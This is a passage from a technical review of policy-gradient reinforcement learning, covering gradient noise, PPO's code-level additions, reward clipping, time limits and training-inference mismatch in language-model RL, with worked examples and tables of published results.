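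These experiments measure noise, but they cannot detect most of the biases described in earlier sections. If every batch omits the outer discount factor, the average of ten million samples omits it too. Updates could match that average perfectly and still not be the gradient of any objective.

### What noisy updates can achieve

An algorithm can ascend its objective even if its gradient estimates have a low cosine with the true gradient. *Differentiable Discrete Event Simulation for Queuing Network Control* (2024) points out that an unbiased estimator with high variance has a low average cosine even though its mean equals the true gradient. In the paper's tests on simulated queues, across 10,080 settings of the policy's parameters, REINFORCE estimates averaged over 1,000 simulated runs were consistently less aligned with the true gradient than estimates made by differentiating through a single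 run.

One can calculate how much progress the noise costs. Suppose that the estimate is unbiased and that the gradient of $J$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. A step of size $\alpha$ then raises $J$, on average, by at least

$$\alpha\lVert g\rVert^2 - \frac{L\alpha^2}{2}(1+n)\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

The best step size is $1/(L(1+n))$, and the guaranteed gain is $r$ times the gain from an exact gradient. At a pairwise cosine of 0.22, each update makes at least 22 per cent of the progress guaranteed without noise, if the step is small enough. At twice the best step size, no gain is guaranteed, which helps explain why these algorithms are so sensitive to the learning rate.

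Noise also averages out over many small updates, as long as the gradient changes little in the meantime. After $N$ updates, the cosine between the total movement and $g$ is about $1/\sqrt{1+n/N}$.

| Pairwise cosine of estimates | One update | 100 updates | 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

Even a cosine of 0.10 is far above chance. A typical policy network for Humanoid has about 29,000 parameters, and two random directions in that many dimensions usually have a cosine of about 0.006.

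Experiments by Sullivan and colleagues provide some evidence that ordinary updates do increase the return. They first plotted how the return of trained agents in 27 tasks changes along gradients estimated from a million steps. In many tasks they found "cliffs", where the return stays level or rises for a short distance and then drops sharply. They chose 12 saved policies near cliffs and 12 others, and trained each for 2,048 more steps with PPO or A2C, a version of A3C. They repeated this with eight combinations of learning rate and batch length.

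| | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Change in return away from cliffs | −0.3 to +4.4% | −0.4 to +0.4% |
| Change in return near cliffs | −8.5 to −0.3% | −0.2 to +0.1% |

Away from cliffs, A2C raised the average return in seven of the eight combinations, although it used only about as much data as one ordinary batch. Near cliffs, it lowered the return every time. An accurate gradient would not prevent this, because the return drops along the gradient and the step is too long. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that PPO avoids the cliffs, but it may do so only by changing the policy very little, since it hardly changed the return anywhere.

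More accurate gradients do not always mean better learning. *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) repeated the measurement of Ilyas and colleagues at 20 points during training. On Reacher, a robot-arm task, the setups that learned better had less accurate gradients. The paper suggests that performance also affects gradient quality. This could happen because the true gradient shrinks as the policy approaches an optimum, while the noise may not, so a successful run can have a low cosine similarity late in training.

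Better estimates can still help. *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (2023) improved PPO's value network by searching among slightly altered copies of it. On Hopper, this significantly changed the agreement between gradient estimates at both training stages the researchers measured. They also note that ordinary PPO solves the task, so its noisier estimates are evidently good enough for it.

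*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) separates noise from bias in a comparison of PPO and GRPO. In its model, an update from $B$ sampled trajectories has an expected cosine with the true gradient of about

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

Here $\nu$ measures the noise, and $c$ is the cosine that remains when noise is negligible, so a biased estimator has $c$ below 1. Suppose PPO has $c=0.6$ and $\nu=100$, while GRPO has $c=0.9$ and $\nu=1000$. With 100 trajectories, PPO's cosine is 0.42 and GRPO's is 0.27. With 10,000 trajectories, PPO's is 0.60 and GRPO's is 0.86. The two cosines are equal at 620 trajectories.

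A biased update can follow the true gradient more closely than an unbiased one when data are scarce. This may be why the biased version of Q-Prop did better. If so, its success fits the approximation view, although the published explanation was wrong. Cosine similarity to the true gradient is less informative for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient by design.

### PPO and TRPO with the same code

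The usual explanation for PPO's advantage over TRPO was its clipping rule. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, compared OpenAI's implementation of PPO with the published description and found nine additions that the paper had omitted or barely mentioned. The code

- limited how far the value network's predictions could move in one round of updates;
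- divided rewards by the running standard deviation of their discounted sum;
- initialised the networks with orthogonal weights, scaled differently in each layer;
- lowered Adam's learning rate during training on some tasks;
- clipped rewards to a fixed range;
- rescaled observations to have a mean of zero and a variance of one;
- clipped the rescaled observations;
- used the hyperbolic tangent as the networks' activation function;
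- limited the overall length of the gradient.

"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" tested all 16 on/off combinations of four implementation choices in PPO: value clipping, reward scaling, initialisation and a falling learning rate. Each combination ran on Humanoid and Walker with five seeds and its own search for the best learning rate. Reward scaling, initialisation and the falling learning rate each had a large effect, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest scores.

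Comparing three variants separates the effects of PPO's code-level additions from those of the algorithm itself. PPO-M keeps PPO's clipped objective but drops the additions. TRPO+ gives TRPO similar additions, and PPO-NoClip keeps PPO's additions but removes clipping. Each figure in the table is the average return of at least 80 agents, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of no more than about 7 per cent either way.

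| Algorithm | Code-level additions | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO-M | No | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO | No | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| TRPO+ | Yes | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| PPO-NoClip | Yes | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |

Engstrom and colleagues summarise these results by the largest effect of each kind of change. Switching between PPO's and TRPO's steps changed the return by at most 242 on Walker, 99 on Hopper and 224 on Humanoid. The additions changed it by up to 557, 421 and 444. But these figures don't show the direction of the change. The 224 on Humanoid, for example, comes from a case where TRPO+ beat PPO.

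A signed split is more informative. Going from plain TRPO to full PPO takes two changes, in either order, and the split below averages each change's effect over both orders.

| | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain from TRPO to PPO | 501 | 470 | 220 |
| Due to the additions | 408 | 397 | 288 |
| Due to PPO's step | 93 | 73 | −68 |

By this measure, the additions account for more than 80 per cent of the gain on Walker and Hopper, and more than 100 per cent on Humanoid. The Humanoid comparison is slightly uneven because TRPO+ also had a schedule for its KL limit, which PPO did not need.

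PPO-NoClip did better than PPO-M on all three tasks, which suggests that clipping matters less than the additions. But the researchers had searched for the best combination of additions for PPO-NoClip, whereas PPO used the standard ones. PPO-NoClip's tuned learning rates were also between 5 and 7.5 times lower than PPO's. These lower rates may have limited the size of its steps, as clipping is meant to, so this experiment does not show that PPO can do without any limit on its steps.

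The results disprove the claim that clipping explains most of PPO's advantage, but they do not show that PPO ignores the expected return, since the scores in the table are returns and the additions raised them under both algorithms. Most of the additions change how the optimiser searches or where it starts, without changing which policies have a high return. Better initial weights, for example, can help an agent reach a higher value of the same objective. Reward clipping is an exception because it can change which policy is best.

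### Which choices matter most

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, ran a much larger test, training over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. They wrote one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and checked that it matched PPO's published performance. Because the best value of one setting often depends on another, they varied related choices together at random rather than one at a time, and always included the learning rate. For each value of a choice, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, roughly what someone would get by trying 20 configurations and keeping the best.

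The initial policy had a surprisingly large effect, though papers rarely mention it. Training went best when the first actions were centred on zero, varied little and hardly depended on the observation. Using smaller initial weights in the policy network's last layer alone raised performance on Humanoid by 66 per cent. Rescaling observations was crucial on every robot except Hopper. The learning rate and the discount factor also mattered greatly.

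Some common additions did not help. Limiting changes in the value network's predictions, the first item on Engstrom and colleagues' list, reduced performance. Rescaling advantages within each small batch made little difference. Rescaling the value network's targets was essential on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but harmful on Walker, and the researchers were not sure why.

The policy's loss function mattered too. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared six loss functions, and PPO's came first on four of the five robots and was among the best on the fifth, HalfCheetah. When they tuned each loss's own settings, PPO still led on Humanoid and Ant, the two hardest tasks. The plain policy gradient and V-trace, which only partly corrects for old data, did worse on all five. PPO may have had an advantage, because the settings that each experiment held fixed were close to its defaults.

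The plain policy gradient's poor results are compatible with the finding that the choice between PPO and TRPO matters little, because both of those algorithms limit how far the policy moves and the plain gradient does not. The researchers attribute the poor results to old data, since agents passed over each batch several times. The theory of the surrogate objective predicts this failure, so it explains why limiting the step is useful, even if it does not explain the difference between PPO and TRPO.

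### One algorithm in five programs

Implementations of the same algorithm can perform very differently. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) tested five implementations of PPO on 56 games. Three exceeded human performance in half of their trials, while the other two did so in fewer than 15 per cent. Those three still differed significantly from one another in nine games. The researchers also repeated an earlier study and found that treating implementations as interchangeable was enough to reverse its outcome.

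If two papers test different formulas in different programs, the better score may come from the program rather than the formula. Comparisons that change one part of a single program avoid most of this problem. Zhang and colleagues tested the missing discount factor this way, and Park and colleagues did the same for the clipping limits.

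## Whether implementation choices change which policy is best

Some implementation choices, unlike most of PPO's code-level additions, change the quantity that training increases and therefore which policy is optimal. Entropy terms have this effect and appear in the formula. Clipped rewards, mishandled time limits and separate programs for sampling and training can also have it, but a reader of the paper may not notice them because they are in the code.

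### Path and end point

An implementation choice changes which policy is best if it would still change the final policy of an agent with exact gradients, unlimited training and no trouble with local optima. The learning rate, the initial weights and the baseline fail this test because they affect only the path of training. Dividing every reward by 10 divides every policy's return by 10, so it doesn't change the best policy either, unless the objective also contains an entropy or KL term with a fixed coefficient. The discount factor can change the best policy, and so can adding 1 to every reward if some policies have longer episodes than others.

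Real training does get stuck, so a choice that affects only the path can still affect the final score. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) measures something close to this distinction. It fits the reward $r_C$ that a language model reaches after an amount of compute $C$ with the curve

$$r_C = r_0 + \frac{A - r_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $r_0$ is the starting reward, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ a measure of how efficiently the model uses compute. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, both longer response limits and larger batches raised $A$. A longer limit allows policies that the model could not follow before, so it can change the best one. A larger batch mainly reduces noise, which would make no difference with exact gradients. The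 measured ceiling can therefore rise even when the best policy stays the same.

### Clipped rewards

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced DQN, an algorithm that learns action values with a deep network and usually takes the action with the highest value. During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with $-1$, but they tested the agent on the real score. Scores vary greatly between games, and this clipping let them use one learning rate for all seven games. They acknowledged that the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. They kept the rule in their better-known 2015 version.

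Clipping can reverse the order of two plans, as these totals show.

| Outcome | Expected score | Expected clipped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Three rewards of 1 | 3 | 3 |
| One reward of 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A 90 per cent chance of 1, otherwise −100 | −9.1 | 0.8 |

An agent whose rewards are clipped to between $-1$ and 1 maximises how often it scores minus how often it loses points. Even with exact gradients and unlimited training, it would prefer three separate one-point rewards to a single reward of 100 points, and would accept some gambles that lose nine points on average. Clipping changes nothing in Pong, where every reward is already 1 or $-1$.

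van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, replaced clipping with a learned rescaling, which they named Pop-Art. The method keeps a running mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the critic's targets and trains the network on the rescaled targets, so its output $g$ represents the value $\sigma g + m$. Whenever $m$ and $\sigma$ change, the method adjusts the last layer's weights so that $\sigma g + m$ stays the same for every input. The true rewards still determine which action has the highest value, so the rescaling affects only the path.

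"Learning values across many orders of magnitude" tested Pop-Art on 57 Atari games with Double DQN, an improved version of DQN. Without reward clipping or Pop-Art's rescaling, the typical gradient size varied between games by a factor of more than a million, so no single step size suited all of them. The factor was almost 10,000 with reward clipping and below 100 with Pop-Art.

Changing the reward also changed how the agents played. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1600 points, but clipping made the reward for a ghost the same as for a pellet. The Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher than the clipped agent. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent targeted the valuable mothership, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where 0 is a random player's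 score and 100 is a human's, the mean difference was 34 points in Pop-Art's favour, but the median was 0.4.

Clipping therefore did better in 25 games, even though it trains on a reward that differs from the game score. One explanation is that the Pop-Art agent did not maximise the game score either. Both agents used $\gamma = 0.99$, so neither gave much weight to rewards more than about a dozen seconds away. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that this discounting explains the result in Time Pilot. Clipping may also suit the design of these games, since *Return-based Scaling* (2021) points out that collecting many rewards of any size is a good strategy in many of them.

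*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) later trained a single agent on all 57 games at once. The agent's median score was 110 per cent of human performance with clipped rewards and 101 per cent with true ones. Without Pop-Art, these scores were about 60 per cent and almost zero. Rescaling thus solved most of the numerical problem, but the true reward still gave no advantage on this measure.

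Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, compressed the values instead of the rewards. Their network learns $h(Q)$, where $h$ is an increasing function that shrinks large numbers. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as the dominant method for unclipped Atari rewards. It preserves the order of actions when outcomes are certain, but can change it when they are random, because the network averages compressed outcomes. If $h$ is a square root, a certain 36 points has a compressed value of 6, while an even chance of 0 or 100 has a compressed value of 5, so the certain 36 ranks higher even though the gamble averages 50 points. The method can therefore also change which policy is best, but unlike reward clipping, it does not treat 1 and 100 as equal.

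Reward clipping remains in use. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains on rewards of $-1$, 0 and 1 but reports the raw game score. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out a similar mismatch in discounting, where Atari papers train with $\gamma < 1$ but report undiscounted scores. He recommends stating both discount factors.

### Time limits

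Most simulated-robot tasks stop after a fixed number of steps, often 1000. The critic is trained to predict the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, or the reward alone if the episode has ended. Code that treats a time limit as a true ending therefore trains the critic as if no reward could follow, even if the robot could have kept walking.

Suppose an agent chooses once between 70 points now, which ends the episode, and a job that pays 1 point per step indefinitely. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the job is worth 100. If training stops every episode after 100 steps and treats the stop as an ending, the job appears to be worth

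$$1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^{99} = 63.4,$$

and the agent takes the 70 points. If the critic instead adds the value of the state where the clock stopped, the total is $63.4 + 0.99^{100}\times 100 = 100$, and the agent takes the job. More training would not correct the first choice.

A critic whose input does not include the time step makes a further error. It gives the same estimate for all 100 steps of the job, and one step in a hundred is treated as the end of all future reward. With one-step targets, the estimate settles at $1/(1 - 0.99\times0.99)$, or about 50, as if the discount factor were 0.98.

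*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) explains that the right way to treat a time limit depends on the task. If the task lasts only 100 steps, the limit is a true ending and the agent needs to know how much time is left. If the limit exists only to give the agent varied starting points, the critic should still count the value of the last state.

They showed the effect on a small grid with a table of values, trained until it converged. One corner was worth 50 and the opposite corner 20, each move cost 1, and episodes stopped after three steps. Three treatments of the limit led to three policies:

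- an agent that knew the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could reach it, and otherwise stayed still;
- an agent whose critic looked past the limit always headed for the 50;
- the standard agent headed for the nearest goal even when it had too little time to get there.

The differences were just as visible with PPO. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, an agent that received the time as an input learned to throw itself forward just before a 300-step limit. This gains distance if the episode ends there, but otherwise the robot falls. An agent whose critic included expected rewards after the limit trained on episodes of only 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million steps. In tests of up to a million steps on Hopper and Walker, agents with this kind of critic significantly outperformed standard PPO. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) later found significant gains from the same correction,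 especially on Ant and HalfCheetah, where episodes more often reach the limit.

Standard PPO still often works adequately. Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons, including long time limits, observations that indirectly reveal the time, and discount factors low enough to mask the effect of not knowing how much time remains. At $\gamma = 1$, PPO without the remaining time as an input often performed much worse.

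### Lost lives

Many Atari games give the player several lives. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues ended each training episode when the agent lost a life, but tested the agent on whole games. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) notes that their paper gave few details of this rule, although the rule was essential to the published scores.

Suppose an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ earns 1 point per step on every life and can win 20 points at once by sacrificing a life that would have lasted another 500 steps. The sacrifice lowers the final score by 480 points. If episodes end only when the game is over, the agent's discounted value is about 100 whether it keeps this life or starts the next one, so the sacrifice looks like a gain of nearly 20. If a lost life ends the episode, the agent compares 20 with about 99 and keeps the life. Ending the episode early leads to a better score here because it offsets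 the effect of discounting.

Treating a lost life as the end of the episode does harm when something carries over from one life to the next. In Breakout, the next life starts with the remaining bricks, but an agent trained under this rule ignores everything after the lost life. *Dopamine* (2018) found that the rule improved scores in some of the simpler games, and cites earlier work in which it hurt performance in other games.

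*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) recommended ending episodes only when the game is over, partly because agents should rely as little as possible on game-specific information. Castro reports that library defaults still differ, with episodes ending when a life is lost in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 but not in Dopamine or Gymnasium, and that this choice can greatly change DQN's performance. Two experiments that use the same algorithm on the same game may therefore train agents towards different best policies.

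### Two programs, two policies

In language-model training, one program usually generates the responses and another computes the gradients. Both load the same parameters $\theta$, but they round numbers differently and add them up in a different order, so they assign slightly different probabilities to each token. Let $\mu_\theta$ be the sampler's policy and $\pi_\theta$ the trainer's. The policy gradient needs responses from $\pi_\theta$, but they come from $\mu_\theta$, so the expected update is

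$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

Suppose the trainer gives token A a probability of $\sigma(\theta) = 0.6$ and the sampler gives it 0.5, with token B as the only alternative. The derivative of $\log\pi_\theta$ is 0.4 for A and $-0.6$ for B. If both tokens earn a reward of 1, neither is better, but the average update is $0.5\times0.4 - 0.5\times0.6 = -0.1$, which moves the trainer's policy towards the sampler's. If both rewards were $-1$, the update would move the two policies apart.

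Subtracting the group's mean reward does not remove this bias. It makes advantages average zero over all responses to a prompt, but not at each point in the text, because a partial response that is more likely than average to end in a correct answer has a positive expected advantage.

Multiplying each sample by $\pi_\theta(y)/\mu_\theta(y)$ corrects the gradient. In the example, the weights are 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B, and the average update becomes zero. For long responses, these weights can be very noisy.

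Even an exact gradient of the trainer's objective can lead to the wrong parameters, because users receive responses from the sampler. Suppose a model makes two independent choices between A and B and earns a reward if they differ. The trainer's probability of A is $\sigma(\theta)$ and the sampler's is $\sigma(\theta + 0.2)$. The trainer's success rate is highest at $\theta = 0$, where it is 50 per cent. There, the sampler chooses A 55 per cent of the time and succeeds in 49.5 per cent of attempts. It would reach 50 per cent at $\theta = -0.2$, so both programs have the same best policy but reach it at different parameters. The gap in success rate closes if one response is best and both programs can give it nearly all the probability.

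### Changing the number format

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, traced the mismatch to BF16, the 16-bit number format that most language-model training uses. BF16 covers a very wide range but is coarse, and the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008. In FP16, an older 16-bit format, the next number is about 1.001. When both programs used FP16, the mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller.

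A clean test used 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. A sound algorithm should bring the model's training accuracy on these problems close to 100 per cent. In BF16, Dr. GRPO without a correction peaked at 73 per cent in one training library and 84 per cent in another, then collapsed. Weighting each token by a capped importance ratio delayed the collapse. The best BF16 method, which weights whole responses and discards those with large ratios, remained stable and reached 95 per cent in training and 34 per cent on AIME 2024. In FP16, the plain policy gradient with importance weights reached 99 per cent in training and 39 per cent on AIME 2024, and the differences between algorithms almost disappeared.

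Qi and colleagues attribute the remaining difference between 95 and 99 per cent to a mismatch between the sampler's policy and the one that training optimised. The comparison does not prove this, because the BF16 method also learned slowly from its noisy weights. A further test supports the broader claim that the mismatch causes the collapse. When they kept training in BF16 but switched the sampler to 32-bit numbers, the run became stable, although sampling took nearly three times as long.

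### Removing the mismatch entirely

A change of number format affects many calculations at once. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the mismatch between sampler and trainer with VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. The first comparison used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so there was no data reuse or clipping. The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks.

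| Sampler | Final training reward | Final reward on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The run with the ordinary sampler improved until about step 280 and then deteriorated. In GRPO runs on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, VeXact kept the training reward around 0.93. With the ordinary sampler, the reward fell to about 0.4 when PPO's ratio used the sampler's probabilities, and eventually to almost zero when the trainer recomputed them. VeXact also did better with two other random seeds.

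Updates in the wrong direction help to explain the damage. In the first ten steps of training on GSM8K, the log-probabilities of 17.3 per cent of sampled tokens moved against the sign of their advantage, whereas none did with VeXact. Capping the weights of single tokens and rejecting whole responses with a large total mismatch recovered much of the loss and came close to VeXact's results.

### Numerical error and old data

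Many systems keep generating responses while the trainer updates the model, so the sampler also works with old parameters. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two errors by asking the trainer for each token's probability at the sampler's parameters $\theta_{\text{old}}$:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}} + \log\frac{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}{\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}.$$

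The first term on the right is the lag from old parameters, and the second is numerical error. With an 8-bit sampler, the numerical error stayed near 0.02 per token throughout training. The lag grew about 100-fold in 40 steps when the sampler kept its initial parameters.

In the thought experiment from the start of the section, old data and numerical error have different effects. If training converges, the parameters stop changing, and the lag disappears the next time the sampler loads them. Old data can therefore ruin a run, but it does not change the end point of a correct algorithm. Numerical error can change that end point because it remains however long training lasts.

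The two errors also need different corrections. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, subtract the sampler's average score at each position. In the example with tokens A and B, subtracting $-0.1$ changes the scores to 0.5 and $-0.5$, so equal rewards again produce no update. Using only the sampler's 32 most likely tokens worked as well as the full average in all their settings, so the sampler does not have to report its whole vocabulary.

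Li and colleagues compared this correction with importance weights capped at 2 by training Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown. The model began at 8.2 per cent accuracy and reached 46.5 per cent when an ordinary 16-bit sampler loaded new parameters at every step. The table shows accuracy after 40 steps with worse samplers, averaged over three runs.

| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Old parameters | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
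| None | 26.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Importance weights | 43.2 | 20.9 | 27.1 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 | 18.4 |
| Importance weights and centering | 46.0 | 32.0 | 30.5 |

Score centering fully repaired the numerical error, but no method fully repaired the lag. This was an extreme test of lag, because the sampler never received new parameters. Li and colleagues' own method uses weighting to correct for the lag and score centering to correct for the numerical error, and it updates the sampler when the weights become too uneven. Its accuracy on this model was 31.7 per cent, about the same as the 30.3 per cent in the last row. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, updating the sampler prevented collapses that the other parts of the method did not prevent.

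### When better precision is not enough

Mixture-of-experts models have larger mismatches, because a tiny rounding difference can make the router choose a different subnetwork. In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained three such models on GSM8K and compared ten ways of handling the mismatch, with three seeds each. These are the average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks for the smallest model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B.

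| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 31.0 ± 0.2 |
| FP16 | 31.0 ± 0.4 |
| Token weights capped at 2 | 31.4 ± 2.5 |
| Exact token weights | 32.5 ± 1.2 |
| Ignoring tokens with extreme weights (IcePop) | 34.2 ± 0.6 |
| Cap that depends on the token's probability | 34.8 ± 0.3 |

The last method, their own, caps the weight at $1 + 2.3(1-p)$, where $p$ is the trainer's probability for the token, because the same disagreement between the programs changes the ratio much more for an uncertain token than for a confident one. The cap is 2.15 at $p = 0.5$ and 1.02 at $p = 0.99$. This method had the highest average on all three models, but its lead over IcePop on the smallest is about the size of the variation between seeds.

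FP16 made almost no difference here, whereas Qi and colleagues found that it clearly helped, including on a mixture-of-experts model. Router disagreements may be one reason, since FP16 reduces them but may not eliminate them. GSM8K's solutions are also short, so rounding errors accumulate over fewer tokens, and Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch in BF16 grows with response length.

Some developers now reduce the mismatch at its source as much as they can. *Avalon-M1* (2026) uses one engine and one set of weights for both sampling and training, computes the final scores for each token in 32-bit precision, and makes the trainer reuse the router's recorded choices. Small numerical differences remain. The lag also remains, because generation runs ahead of training to save time.
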